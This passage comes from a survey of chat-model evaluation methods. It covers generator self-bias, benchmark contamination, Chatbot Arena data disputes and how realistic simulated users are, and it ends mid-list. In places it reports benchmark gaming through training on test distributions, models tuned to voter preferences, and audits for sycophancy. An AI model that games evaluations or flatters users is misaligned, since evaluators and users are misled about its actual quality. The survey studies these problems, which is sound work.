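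The new set had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the original, but chance would have moved the other models' results as well. A judge's taste can't explain the result either, because the planted flaws serve as the answer key. However, these items contain whole conversations written by the generator, so they can reveal far more of its habits than a one-line prompt could.

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, found that models did on average only 0.5 percentage points better on tasks generated by their own family (models from the same developer). Individual results ranged from 28.2 points better to 19.0 points worse. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. Without its family's tasks, it would have dropped from second place to a near-tie for third.

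Such gaps don't always mean favouritism, because a family may write easier or harder tasks. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own results, which they call typically modest in aggregate. In computer science, GPT models did 2.6 points better on their own family's questions, while Qwen did 3.1 points worse and Claude 9.1 points worse. The published averages allow a rough correction for difficulty. The panel of models scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's questions than on the others, which accounts for all of Qwen's gap. Claude's questions were only about 3 points harder than the rest, so most of its disadvantage remains unexplained.

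Two other studies found no favouritism. For *DevBench* (2026), three models from different families wrote code-completion tasks, and hidden checks tested whether the completed code worked. Models did not score significantly differently on tasks written by a member of their own family, and the model rankings on the three sets of tasks correlated at 0.91 or more. The task writers were older than the models under test, so the study provides evidence about favouritism within families, not about how a model does on its own test. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) used four model families to generate tests in which models look for anomalies in text. None of the four came first on its own test.

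Self-bias therefore occurs in some cases but far from all. It seems most likely when the generator also judges the answers or supplies the answer key, or when its writing makes up much of the test. Short English chat prompts with a separate judge should carry less risk, although none of these studies tested exactly that combination.

### Choosing a defence

The simplest defence is to generate the test with a model that isn't being tested. Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude test three open models on Bemba, and with each of them Gemma came first, Mistral second and Qwen third. The three open models differed widely in quality, which made them fairly easy to rank. A tester comparing all the leading models has no equally strong generator left, but Pombal and colleagues found that much smaller models can write useful prompts. The generator should also be unrelated to the models under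 test. That can be hard to ensure with models such as DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, which combines the work of two developers.

If every available generator is also under test, a pool of several generators is the next best choice. The tester should record which model wrote each prompt, so that each model can then easily be rescored without the prompts from its own family. In *DynamicMCPBench*, this check left the ranking of the 24 models almost unchanged (a Spearman correlation of 0.997) but exposed the problem with GLM-5.1. Each model's two scores come from slightly different sets of prompts, so a small change may only reflect a difference in difficulty.

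Judging needs a separate safeguard. *CoEval* (2026) bars judges from scoring any model from their own vendor, which prevents direct favouritism but means that different judges score different models. A strict judge could therefore put some models at a disadvantage. Testers can correct for that by having the judges score a common set of answers first.

Some testers restrict the generator instead. For *SOMA* (2026), a test of video understanding, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and was also tested. It could only fill in fixed templates, and the answers came from existing annotations of the videos. The team also removed questions that Gemini and at least one other model could answer without seeing the video. These measures suit questions about facts in a recording. For chat, fixed templates would bring back the problems with slot wording that Chalkidis found. A diversity filter on freely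 written prompts is probably better, provided another model does the judging.

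## Contamination and training on the test distribution

A generated test can be free of self-bias and still favour a model trained on the test prompts or similar ones. The training data may contain the exact prompt, a paraphrase, or only other prompts from the same source. The table gives an example of each case, using the invented message about a deposit as the test prompt.

| Case | Text in the training data |
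|---|---|
| Exact copy | "landlord kept my deposit for PAINT?? was there 2 yrs can he do that" |
| Paraphrase | "Can a landlord use my deposit to pay for repainting after a two-year tenancy?" |
| Same source | "boss wont pay my last week bc i quit, is that legal" |

Exact copies and paraphrases of test prompts are contamination. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls heavy training on the same kind of task as the test "biased overtraining" and treats it as a way to deceive an evaluation. That judgment is too harsh for chat data, because training on real users' messages also makes a model more useful. But the score still misleads readers, since the model may handle messages from the site that supplied the test prompts better than messages from other people.

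### Word overlap and embedding similarity

To find contamination, developers search their training data for the test items. The usual method looks for shared runs of words, called n-grams. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) works with characters instead. It takes a 50-character stretch from each word of a test item onwards and calculates

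$$\eta = \frac{\text{stretches that appear in the training data}}{\text{all stretches in the test item}}$$

An item is clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

Both methods easily miss paraphrases. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give the example of a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the paraphrase, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three of them. The longest word sequences that the two versions share are four words long, such as "muffins for her friends". If the training data contains only the paraphrase, a search for 13-word sequences finds nothing and $\eta$ is 0, even though a model that has learned the answer to the paraphrase can give the same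 answer to the original.

Embedding similarity compares meanings. It is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Identical texts score 1. The two versions of Janet's problem should score high, because almost every phrase in one has a counterpart in the other, but a different problem about selling eggs may score high too. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduces an open model, tried embeddings but found it hard to distinguish paraphrases from texts that were merely of the same kind, so it used 8-word runs instead. Yang and colleagues use an embedding search to find the closest training items, then use a strong model such as GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a paraphrase.

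Word overlap is still used because it is simple and fast. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, removed documents that shared a run of eight tokens with a benchmark item, and it acknowledges that this won't find paraphrases or translations.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such filters miss. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, another open model, for differently worded versions of test questions. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. That figure is low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which left mainly the duplicates that filters miss.

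### How much a paraphrase helps

Yang and colleagues found that training Llama-2-13B on paraphrased test questions raised its score from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Training it on a Chinese translation of MMLU's questions and answer options raised its MMLU score to 80.9%. These are extreme cases, because the added training used little other data and made 16 passes through the MMLU paraphrases.

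Spiesberger and colleagues tested a more realistic amount of contamination. They split the 250 questions in MuSR, a test made up of mystery stories and similar puzzles written by GPT-4, into two halves. They then mixed four reworded versions of each question from the first half into 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the second half than copies trained without the reworded questions. The added data contained no version of the second-half questions, so the gain must come from practice on similar ones.

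The level of contamination was still fairly high. Four in 10,000 is a plausible rate for one question, but 125 questions were duplicated at once, so MuSR material made up 5% of the training data. For Olmo, part of the gap between the contaminated and uncontaminated copies arose because the uncontaminated copy got worse during training.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern shallow generalization, meaning that gains spread to other questions in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. The evidence that gains mostly don't reach related benchmarks is weaker. Olmo scored close to chance on the test they compared with MuSR, so a difference would have been hard to detect. In programming, gains did spread to a related benchmark, as training on reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, another coding test, from 55% to 67%.

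### How fresh are Arena's prompts?

Chatbot Arena collects new prompts every day, which should make exact copies rare. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles (votes between two models) from May to December 2024. It counted two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any earlier day, and less than 1% matched a prompt in a popular benchmark.

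Many of the repeats are easy to explain. Variations of "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. When a new model came out, visitors quickly asked it how many r's are in "strawberry". People also sent the same prompt several times in a row to see how different models would answer it. When the comparison included prompts from the same day, only 65% were unique, but this rose to 80% once the organisers removed repeats by the same user.

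They chose the threshold of 0.7 by reading examples and deciding when two prompts asked the same thing. A higher threshold would count more prompts as fresh, so the 75% is a rough estimate. Other teams use different thresholds. For example, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) treats pairs below 0.75 as unrelated, although scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable.

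Arena also has an interest in the result, because freshness is one of its main selling points. It published a sample of prompt pairs so that others could check the threshold, but its critics provide a better check. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 197,217 prompts that Arena had sent to models from Cohere, an AI company, between November 2024 and April 2025. It found that 7.3% of the prompts from December appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including near-copies. Removing duplicates reduced the data by 20% on average. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they have the opposite interest, but their figures also suggest that most prompts are new.

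But "fresh" here means only that a prompt differs from earlier Arena prompts. The analysis doesn't compare prompts with any model's training data, so it can't show whether a model was trained on thousands of similar messages from the same visitors.

### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy was trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step, or about 166,000 examples. The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The other examples came from a proprietary collection covering instruction following, multilingual tasks, maths and code.

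Each copy then answered the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, which come from Arena's logs, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The copies also took MMLU.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 points, a relative gain of 112%, and most of the improvement came with the first 30%. With 500 prompts, a gain that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. MMLU accuracy fell slightly.

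Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is highly specific to Arena, but MMLU is a poor test of this, because a model can become much better at conversation without learning new facts. The Arena examples may also have taught the models a style of answer that GPT-4o rates highly, which would help on any chat benchmark. Since Arena prompts recur, some training examples may have been near-copies of test prompts.

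Running the three copies on WildBench and on a set of new handwritten prompts would help decide between these explanations. If they gained 26 points there too, the Arena data had produced a generally better chat model.

### Unequal access and Arena's reply

The experiment matters more if some companies get much more Arena data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share from the number of battles its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models (downloadable by anyone, but under a restrictive licence) together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

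They give several reasons for the gap:

- Arena showed some models far more often. In samples of roughly 100 to 200 battles a day, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34%, while the figure for Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%.
- Companies could test unreleased models under code names. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4.
- Arena retired open models more often than proprietary ones, and a retired model stops receiving prompts.
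- A company that runs its own model on its own servers sees every prompt the model receives. If a third party hosts the model, its developer can request only 20% of the data.

LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 112% gain was on Arena-Hard, a fixed set with an LLM judge, and is not evidence about the live site. LMArena is right about the live site, but the gain is still a concern for people who use Arena-Hard. Nvidia, for example, still included Arena-Hard 2.0 among the results for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

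The organisers also put the share of open models at 40.9%, whereas the paper gave 8.8%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. If open-weight models count as open, Singh and colleagues' own figures add up to 38.6%.

A third disagreement is over how much a company gains by testing many versions and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues found gains of 50 points or more on Arena's rating scale in simulations. Arena's organisers reply that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread in quality between the versions. They put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and say it disappears as new votes arrive. Their estimate applies when the versions are equally good. If the versions differ in quality, picking the best one brings a lasting gain, which is deserved because the published model is better.

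A company can also tune a model to voters' tastes. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but only some of the prompts and answers. It also said that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, the new model's score would be provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any score based on votes from before a release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

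These rules mainly address how companies select the best version of a model. Access to data has changed less. Companies may still test several unreleased models at once, and Arena still gives them conversation data to help improve them. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposes releasing all the data. That would be fairer, but it would also let every developer train on data from the same source as the test.

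### Chat logs as training data

Developers also train on the public logs that benchmark makers use. *WildChat* used its own log to train a model, WildLlama. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) keeps WildChat's prompts and adds new answers from open models. It included about 247,000 of these conversations in a training mix and scored models on tests that included MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on WildChat prompts and tested it on benchmarks including Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

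None of these studies tested a model on prompts from the log it had trained on. But the same models would have an advantage on Wild-Hard-Auto, whose prompts come from WildChat. Lin and colleagues used unpublished conversations for WildBench, which protects it against exact copies in training data, but a developer can still train on a million other messages from the same site.

Anyone who uses one log for both training and testing has to split it carefully. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a good way to do this. The researchers, who were training models to imitate WildChat's users, first removed stock queries that many people had pasted in. This cut the number of English conversations by 36%, from 474,405 to 301,396. They then kept each user's conversations on the same side of the split. A random split would have left many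 near-copies on both sides.

Developers' own decontamination reports are limited evidence that a test is uncontaminated. K2-Horizon's developers found little contamination, but they checked only the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, and only for word overlap. Tulu 3's developers treated a training set as contaminated only if it overlapped with more than 2% of the items in a test, so each training set could match up to ten prompts in a 500-prompt benchmark and still pass.

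### Whether newly generated prompts escape

A long prompt that a model wrote today is very unlikely to appear word for word in older training data, but a paraphrase is more plausible. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks that GPT-3.5 had written for training. Presumably GPT-3.5 had been trained on the problems and reproduced them without anyone asking it to. A model that writes test prompts could reproduce common training prompts in the same way.

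Training on prompts similar to those in the test is the larger concern. Developers train on a great deal of model-written text, and a test from the same generator may closely resemble it. They could also deliberately train on prompts made to resemble the test. Pombal and colleagues paid one cent per prompt, so 50,000 prompts made with their form would cost $500 at that rate.

The MuSR experiment is one direct test of this, because its stories are model-written and the gain extended to unseen ones. Another is *BeyondBench* (2025), whose reasoning problems come from programs that can produce new ones indefinitely, so no two tests need to be the same. After training on such problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the hardest group rose from 16.4% to 28.6%. *BeyondBench* calls this gain modest and argues that training can't remove the problems' underlying difficulty. That may be right, but the score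 still rose by almost three quarters without the model having to memorise a test item.

Training on texts that only loosely resemble a test may not improve accuracy on it. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on the texts in its corpus that were closest to MuSR but weren't duplicates, accuracy barely changed. But those texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and prompts from the same generator and the same form would probably be much more alike.

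All these tests have correct answers, so the size of the effect on open-ended chat prompts is unknown. To measure it, a researcher could train one copy of a model on prompts from a generator and another on real messages, with one model writing the training answers for both. Both copies would then take a new test from that generator and a handwritten test. If the first copy did better only on the generated test, the likely reason would be familiarity with the generator's prompts.

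### Private sets and regular renewal

The most obvious protection is to write prompts by hand and keep them unpublished. Developers then can't find copies online, and they have no large public collection in the same style to train on. Testing a closed model weakens this protection, because the tester has to send the prompts to the company's servers and then rely on its promise not to train on them. Readers also can't check the quality of a private set, such as the internal chat benchmark among Nvidia's results for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

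Replacing test prompts with new ones works even if the old ones leak. Yang and colleagues call for fresh exams that testers use only once, and Spiesberger and colleagues suggest drawing items at random from a growing pool. But a new edition may be easier or harder than the last, so testers should run some of the same models on both. Replacing prompts also does little to counter training on earlier prompts from the same source. Arena's prompts change every day, but a developer with last month's data still knows roughly what visitors will ask next month.

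The best defence against contamination and training on the test distribution is a second test from a different source. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance. For a chat model that has gained 20 points on Arena-Hard, 200 private handwritten prompts would be enough. The margin of error on the gain would be about 10 points, which is small enough to tell whether most of the improvement disappears on the new prompts.

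## Whether generated prompts and users pass for real ones

A tester who replaces leaked prompts with ones generated by a language model needs to know whether the replacements resemble what users send. If they don't, the scores won't measure how a model treats real users. Researchers measure this resemblance in four main ways, and the same prompts can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures of realism

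| Measure | How it works | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human guesses | People read a prompt or conversation and guess whether a real user wrote it | Anything that strikes a reader as odd | Habits that only show across many prompts |
| Model judges | A language model makes the same guess, often with a real example beside it | Much the same, at lower cost | The same habits, and anything that conflicts with the judge's idea of a user |
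| Trained classifiers | A program learns from labelled examples of both kinds, then sorts new ones | Any consistent difference, including ones readers overlook | Whether the difference matters |
| Comparison of distributions | Researchers count a feature, such as message length, in both sets | Wrong proportions, even if every prompt looks real | Features that nobody thought to count |

People's guesses about whether a prompt is real depend on what they expect real prompts to look like. When Chalkidis had annotators rank prompts by realism, the guidelines included a warning that a formal, polished request for writing help can be real.

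Ratings of how closely simulated users (language models that play the user in a conversation) resemble real ones vary with the model that judges them. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that when GPT-4o played the user, its average similarity to real Chatbot Arena users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 out of 1 across judges. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, agreed moderately well with human annotators. Its similarity scores correlated with theirs at 0.61 to 0.70, and its choices of the more human of two conversations correlated with theirs at 0.53 to 0.67.

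On two of the four datasets, this judge preferred Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's simulated users to the real ones, so its choices evidently reflected its own idea of a person. Sounding human is also different from behaving like a particular user. When the team gave Claude only a short topic instead of a full description of the user's goal, its rate of passing for the human rose from 62% to 84% on one dataset, but its similarity to the actual users fell slightly.

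Classifier results usually come as an AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random simulated message a higher "simulated" score $s$ than a random real one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{simulated}} > s_{\text{real}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

For distributions, a common measure is the total variation distance. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of real and simulated messages in category $i$, it is

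$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose 10% of real tenants thank the chatbot for its answer, 20% complain and 70% do neither, while the figures for simulated tenants are 60%, 0% and 40%. The distance between the two groups is 50%, so half of the simulated tenants would have to change category to match the real ones. Each simulated tenant who thanks the chatbot might still look realistic when considered alone.

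### Base models write more realistic prompts

In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program built generators that turn a description of a prompt into a realistic prompt. They used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They showed Llama 3.1 405B many pairs of descriptions and real prompts, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 such pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000.

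The team compared the generated prompts with 100 WildChat prompts that it had held back. Prompts from all three generators were much harder to tell from the real ones than those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a chat model. Haiku did far worse than Llama 405B even when it was also shown many examples. The two fine-tuned models followed the descriptions better than Llama 405B did, and testers need a generator to follow descriptions so that they can control what a test covers.

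A likely reason is that assistant training teaches a model to write complete, well-organised text, while users' messages are often incomplete and disorganised. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained Llama models on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the chatbot's. Models trained from a base version predicted real users' messages better than those trained from a chat version. On a measure of word variety in opening messages, their larger model, UserLM-8b, scored 94.6%, real users 94.0%, and GPT-4o playing a user 74.4%.

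But a generator trained on WildChat learns to imitate WildChat's users. When the Anthropic fellows tested the generators on 45 descriptions based on one researcher's requests to a coding agent, every generator did worse than on WildChat. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model did best, although the margins of error were large.

### A realistic first message in an unrealistic conversation

The fellows then added the Llama 405B generator to Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another for bad behaviour over many turns. The auditor could describe the message it wanted, receive several versions and choose one to send. They ran ten audits on each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

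To measure realism, a judge model compared one test conversation with one real WildChat conversation and tried to identify the test. The real ones came from a set of 25 in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation. With the generator, first messages passed for real 47% of the time, up from 23% and close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing, but whole conversations became no more realistic.

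A second model went through the judge's reasoning to find out why. The main giveaways were the harmful scenarios and the way the conversations escalated. Within a few messages, a simulated tenant might go from asking about the paint to asking how to forge a receipt and then how to threaten the landlord. Although a real person could have sent any one of those messages, few people would send them all in that order.

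The harmful scenarios are weaker evidence of a flaw in the tests than the steady escalation is. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it still often cited a harmful situation but rarely mentioned escalation. Judges may tend to label conversations about disturbing topics as tests, whereas steady escalation seems to distinguish the tests from real conversations. The team decided the generator wasn't worth adding to Petri in its current form and suggested working on the plots of the conversations instead.

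### Simulated users are too wordy and too pleased

Testers use simulated users because a fixed script can't react to what the model under test says. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises benchmarks with prewritten turns, such as MT-Bench, for shallow conversations. It calls real users the gold standard, but they are expensive.

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared a simulated user with people in conversational search, where a person looks for information over several turns. The people's messages averaged 12.8 words. The team tried to make the simulated user more realistic by changing its prompt, and then by fine-tuning a small model on the people's messages.

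| Simulated user | Words per message | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 37.5 | 0.88 |
| Prompt refined over several rounds | 11.0 | 0.85 |
| Prompt with real messages as examples | 12.3 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 12.3 | 0.45 |

Refining the prompt fixed the length of the simulated messages but left other differences. Of the simulated messages, 39% were polite, compared with 12% of the real ones, and none were very short. Only fine-tuning brought the AUC down to chance.

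Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people can't recognise the fine-tuned user. Three annotators identified the default user in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11. Guessing would give about 15, though, and the chance of 4 or fewer correct guesses is about 1 in 30,000, so at least one annotator had apparently noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The fine-tuned user's vocabulary was also narrower than that of the "real" messages. Those messages came from the organisers of a search competition, so they are human-written test inputs rather than messages from a log.

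Evidence from customer service also suggests that prompting has limits. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored simulated customers from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched real ones in their behaviour, the results they produced and their feedback. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best of 31 simulated customers scored 76.0. Giving GPT-5-mini a prompt that described how real customers differ from simulated ones made some features more realistic, but the model's overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial covered only 50 tasks, and a better prompt might still help.

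*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents realsim, which compares real and simulated users in ordinary chat on eight dimensions. It uses about 1,000 conversations selected from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user spent at least four turns on one task. The conversations cover 16 areas, such as nutrition, job applications and poetry. A model summarised each task, and simulated users then tried to complete it with GPT-4o mini as the chatbot. The table shows how simulated users based on prompted chat models differed from the real ones.

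| Level | Dimension | Main difference from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the message | Intent | More requests for methods and analysis |
| | Feedback | Much more praise |
| State of the user | Emotion | More joy |
| | Identity | More about relationships, past events and plans |
| | Knowledge | Poor match on general health and politics |
| Form of the text | Length | 309 to 2,102 words per conversation, against 150 |
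| | Language | More varied vocabulary, usually easier to read |
| | Errors | Usually far fewer |

Most of these differences make the chatbot's job easier, since simulated users supply more context and are more easily satisfied.

UserLM was closest to real users on most dimensions. Its total variation distance for feedback was 6.7%, compared with 25% to 45% for the prompted models. It had an advantage because its training data and some of the test conversations both came from WildChat. It wrote only 90 words per conversation, partly because the team rejected any message over 25 words.

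Simulated users disclosed even more when given a detailed persona, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. For GPT-5.2, the distance on identity rose from 58% to 92%. The model presumably treats every detail in its persona as something to mention, while real people leave most personal details out of their requests.

### Why readers may miss what a classifier finds

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging human test. The method starts with a real message from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. A model infers who might have sent it and writes a profile with an occupation, a personality and relevant memories. The simulated user sees this profile, but the agent under test doesn't. Fixed rules require the simulated user to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and check the agent's work.

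Annotators read 16 conversations of each kind without knowing the source and judged whether the user was a person or an AI. They judged the user human 75% of the time for real sessions and 72% for PersonaForge. The figure was 66% when the team removed parts of the profile, and 62% when a model invented the profile first and then the request.

The percentages are consistent with two annotators each reading every conversation, which would give 32 judgments per kind. The gap between 75% and 72% would then be a single judgment, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The annotators agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. PersonaForge's users may be excellent imitations, or these annotators may have been guessing. Lv and colleagues also equalised the number of turns and the formatting, which made the reading test fairer but removed differences that a classifier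 could have used.

Even an attentive reader learns little from one message. Take the politeness figures from the AutoSim study, 39% for the refined simulated user and 12% for people. If half the messages are simulated and a reader labels every polite one as simulated, the share of correct labels is

$$\frac{0.39 + (1 - 0.12)}{2} = 0.635$$

Now suppose the reader gets 20 messages from the same source and calls the set simulated if at least five are polite. If the messages are independent, the reader will be right about 93% of the time. A classifier still sorts messages one at a time, but it has learned from many labelled examples which features to look for, and it can combine dozens of weak clues like politeness.

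Variety is especially hard to judge from single examples. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* (Wu and Khatua) tests a model on a Reddit post about whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives. With a careful prompt, the model wrote plausible comments that took a side, but it kept giving much the same reasons. Real people also mocked the post, responded with quite different emotions, or analysed why Reddit was becoming more political.

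Wu and Khatua then measured how predictable the comments were to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-4o mini's comments were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while the real ones covered a much wider range and were less predictable overall. If models from different developers write such similar text, pooling several generators may reduce self-bias without adding much variety. The narrow range matters most to testers estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use.

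### When realism changes the result

An unrealistic simulated user matters only if it changes the tester's conclusions. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked for this by running a search engine on messages from their real and simulated users. They scored the results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top.

| Source of the message | Overestimate on 116 harder turns |
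|---|---|
| Default simulated user | +0.136 |
| Default messages cut to a realistic length | +0.071 |
| Simulated user told to be brief | +0.087 |
| Fine-tuned simulated user | +0.014 |

The real messages scored only 0.016 on these turns, so the default simulated user made a nearly useless search engine look passable. On the 86% of turns where the real message retrieved nothing relevant, the default user's message retrieved something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned user's. Making the simulated messages a realistic length removed less than half of the bias, because the simulated users also asked for different things than real users did.

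None of the simulated users had a detectable bias on 41 easier turns. The method's ranking of search systems also agreed well with official assessors' ratings, because the ranking depended on how a model judged the search results, not on how the simulated user wrote. The size of the bias probably also depends on the search engine. The engine in this test matches words, so it does badly with short messages that rely on earlier turns. In another of the team's tests, adding the missing context raised the score of the same kind of engine from 0.088 to 0.225.

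Customer-service agents also tend to score higher with simulated users than with real ones. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

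A lower score for the assistant doesn't prove that the simulated user is more realistic. In Naous and colleagues' tests on coding and maths, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% with a simulated user based on GPT-4o to 57.4% with UserLM, which they read as a more realistic estimate. In τ-bench, UserLM also produced a lower success rate than human users did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rate to UserLM's difficulty in following complex instructions. Some of the drop in coding and maths may have the same cause.

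Tests with simulated users can also overstate or understate how often an agent succeeds with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of runs with simulated users, it succeeded with only 39% of people in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31%. Part of the second gap comes from how the tasks were selected, since the agent can fail a task five times in a row by chance.

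A simulated user can be realistic for some customers and misleading for others. The agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users were a worse guide to the second group.

Scores also depend on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced the Claude model playing the user with a newer one, GPT-4o's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks rose from 67% to 76%. On PersonaForge's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.2% when it also played the user, but 79.7% when GPT-5.5 did. Lv and colleagues report that the systems' ranking stayed the same, so the choice of user model matters most when a tester wants to know how often an agent succeeds.

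*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared giving questions directly to a model with having real people work out the answers in a chat with it. It used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

A model's accuracy on its own poorly predicted people's accuracy when they used it. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, but it would have been at least 0.88 if the two had differed only by random variation. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama on its own, but its advantage shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbots straight away, and to 5 when they first tried the questions themselves.

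People changed the results mainly by changing the prompt. Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters nearly the whole question and accepts the model's answer. Many participants asked a related question or left out a number the model needed. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which the person got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, which helps explain why the gap between the models shrank.

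The participants were paid volunteers who had the full question on the screen. People asking about their own problems have no such text to copy, so they may well leave out more details. But they know their situation and may notice a bad answer sooner.

Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these conversations to play the user. On new questions, the simulated user's results with the GPT-4o chatbot correlated with people's at 0.63, up from 0.41 before fine-tuning. With Llama as the chatbot, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.65. But Llama's accuracy on the ordinary benchmark, with no user, already correlated at 0.61, so the fine-tuned user added very little and the one without fine-tuning was clearly worse than no user.

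Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area. If the agents rank differently with people than with simulated users, the tester should rely on the results from people.

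## Forecasts checked against deployed use

If test prompts are realistic enough, a model should fail on them about as often as it later fails with real users. A developer can check this by predicting failure rates before a release and measuring them afterwards. Agreement with a human ranking shows only that the models are in the same order, so it can't replace this check.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

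OpenAI published a large check of this kind in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
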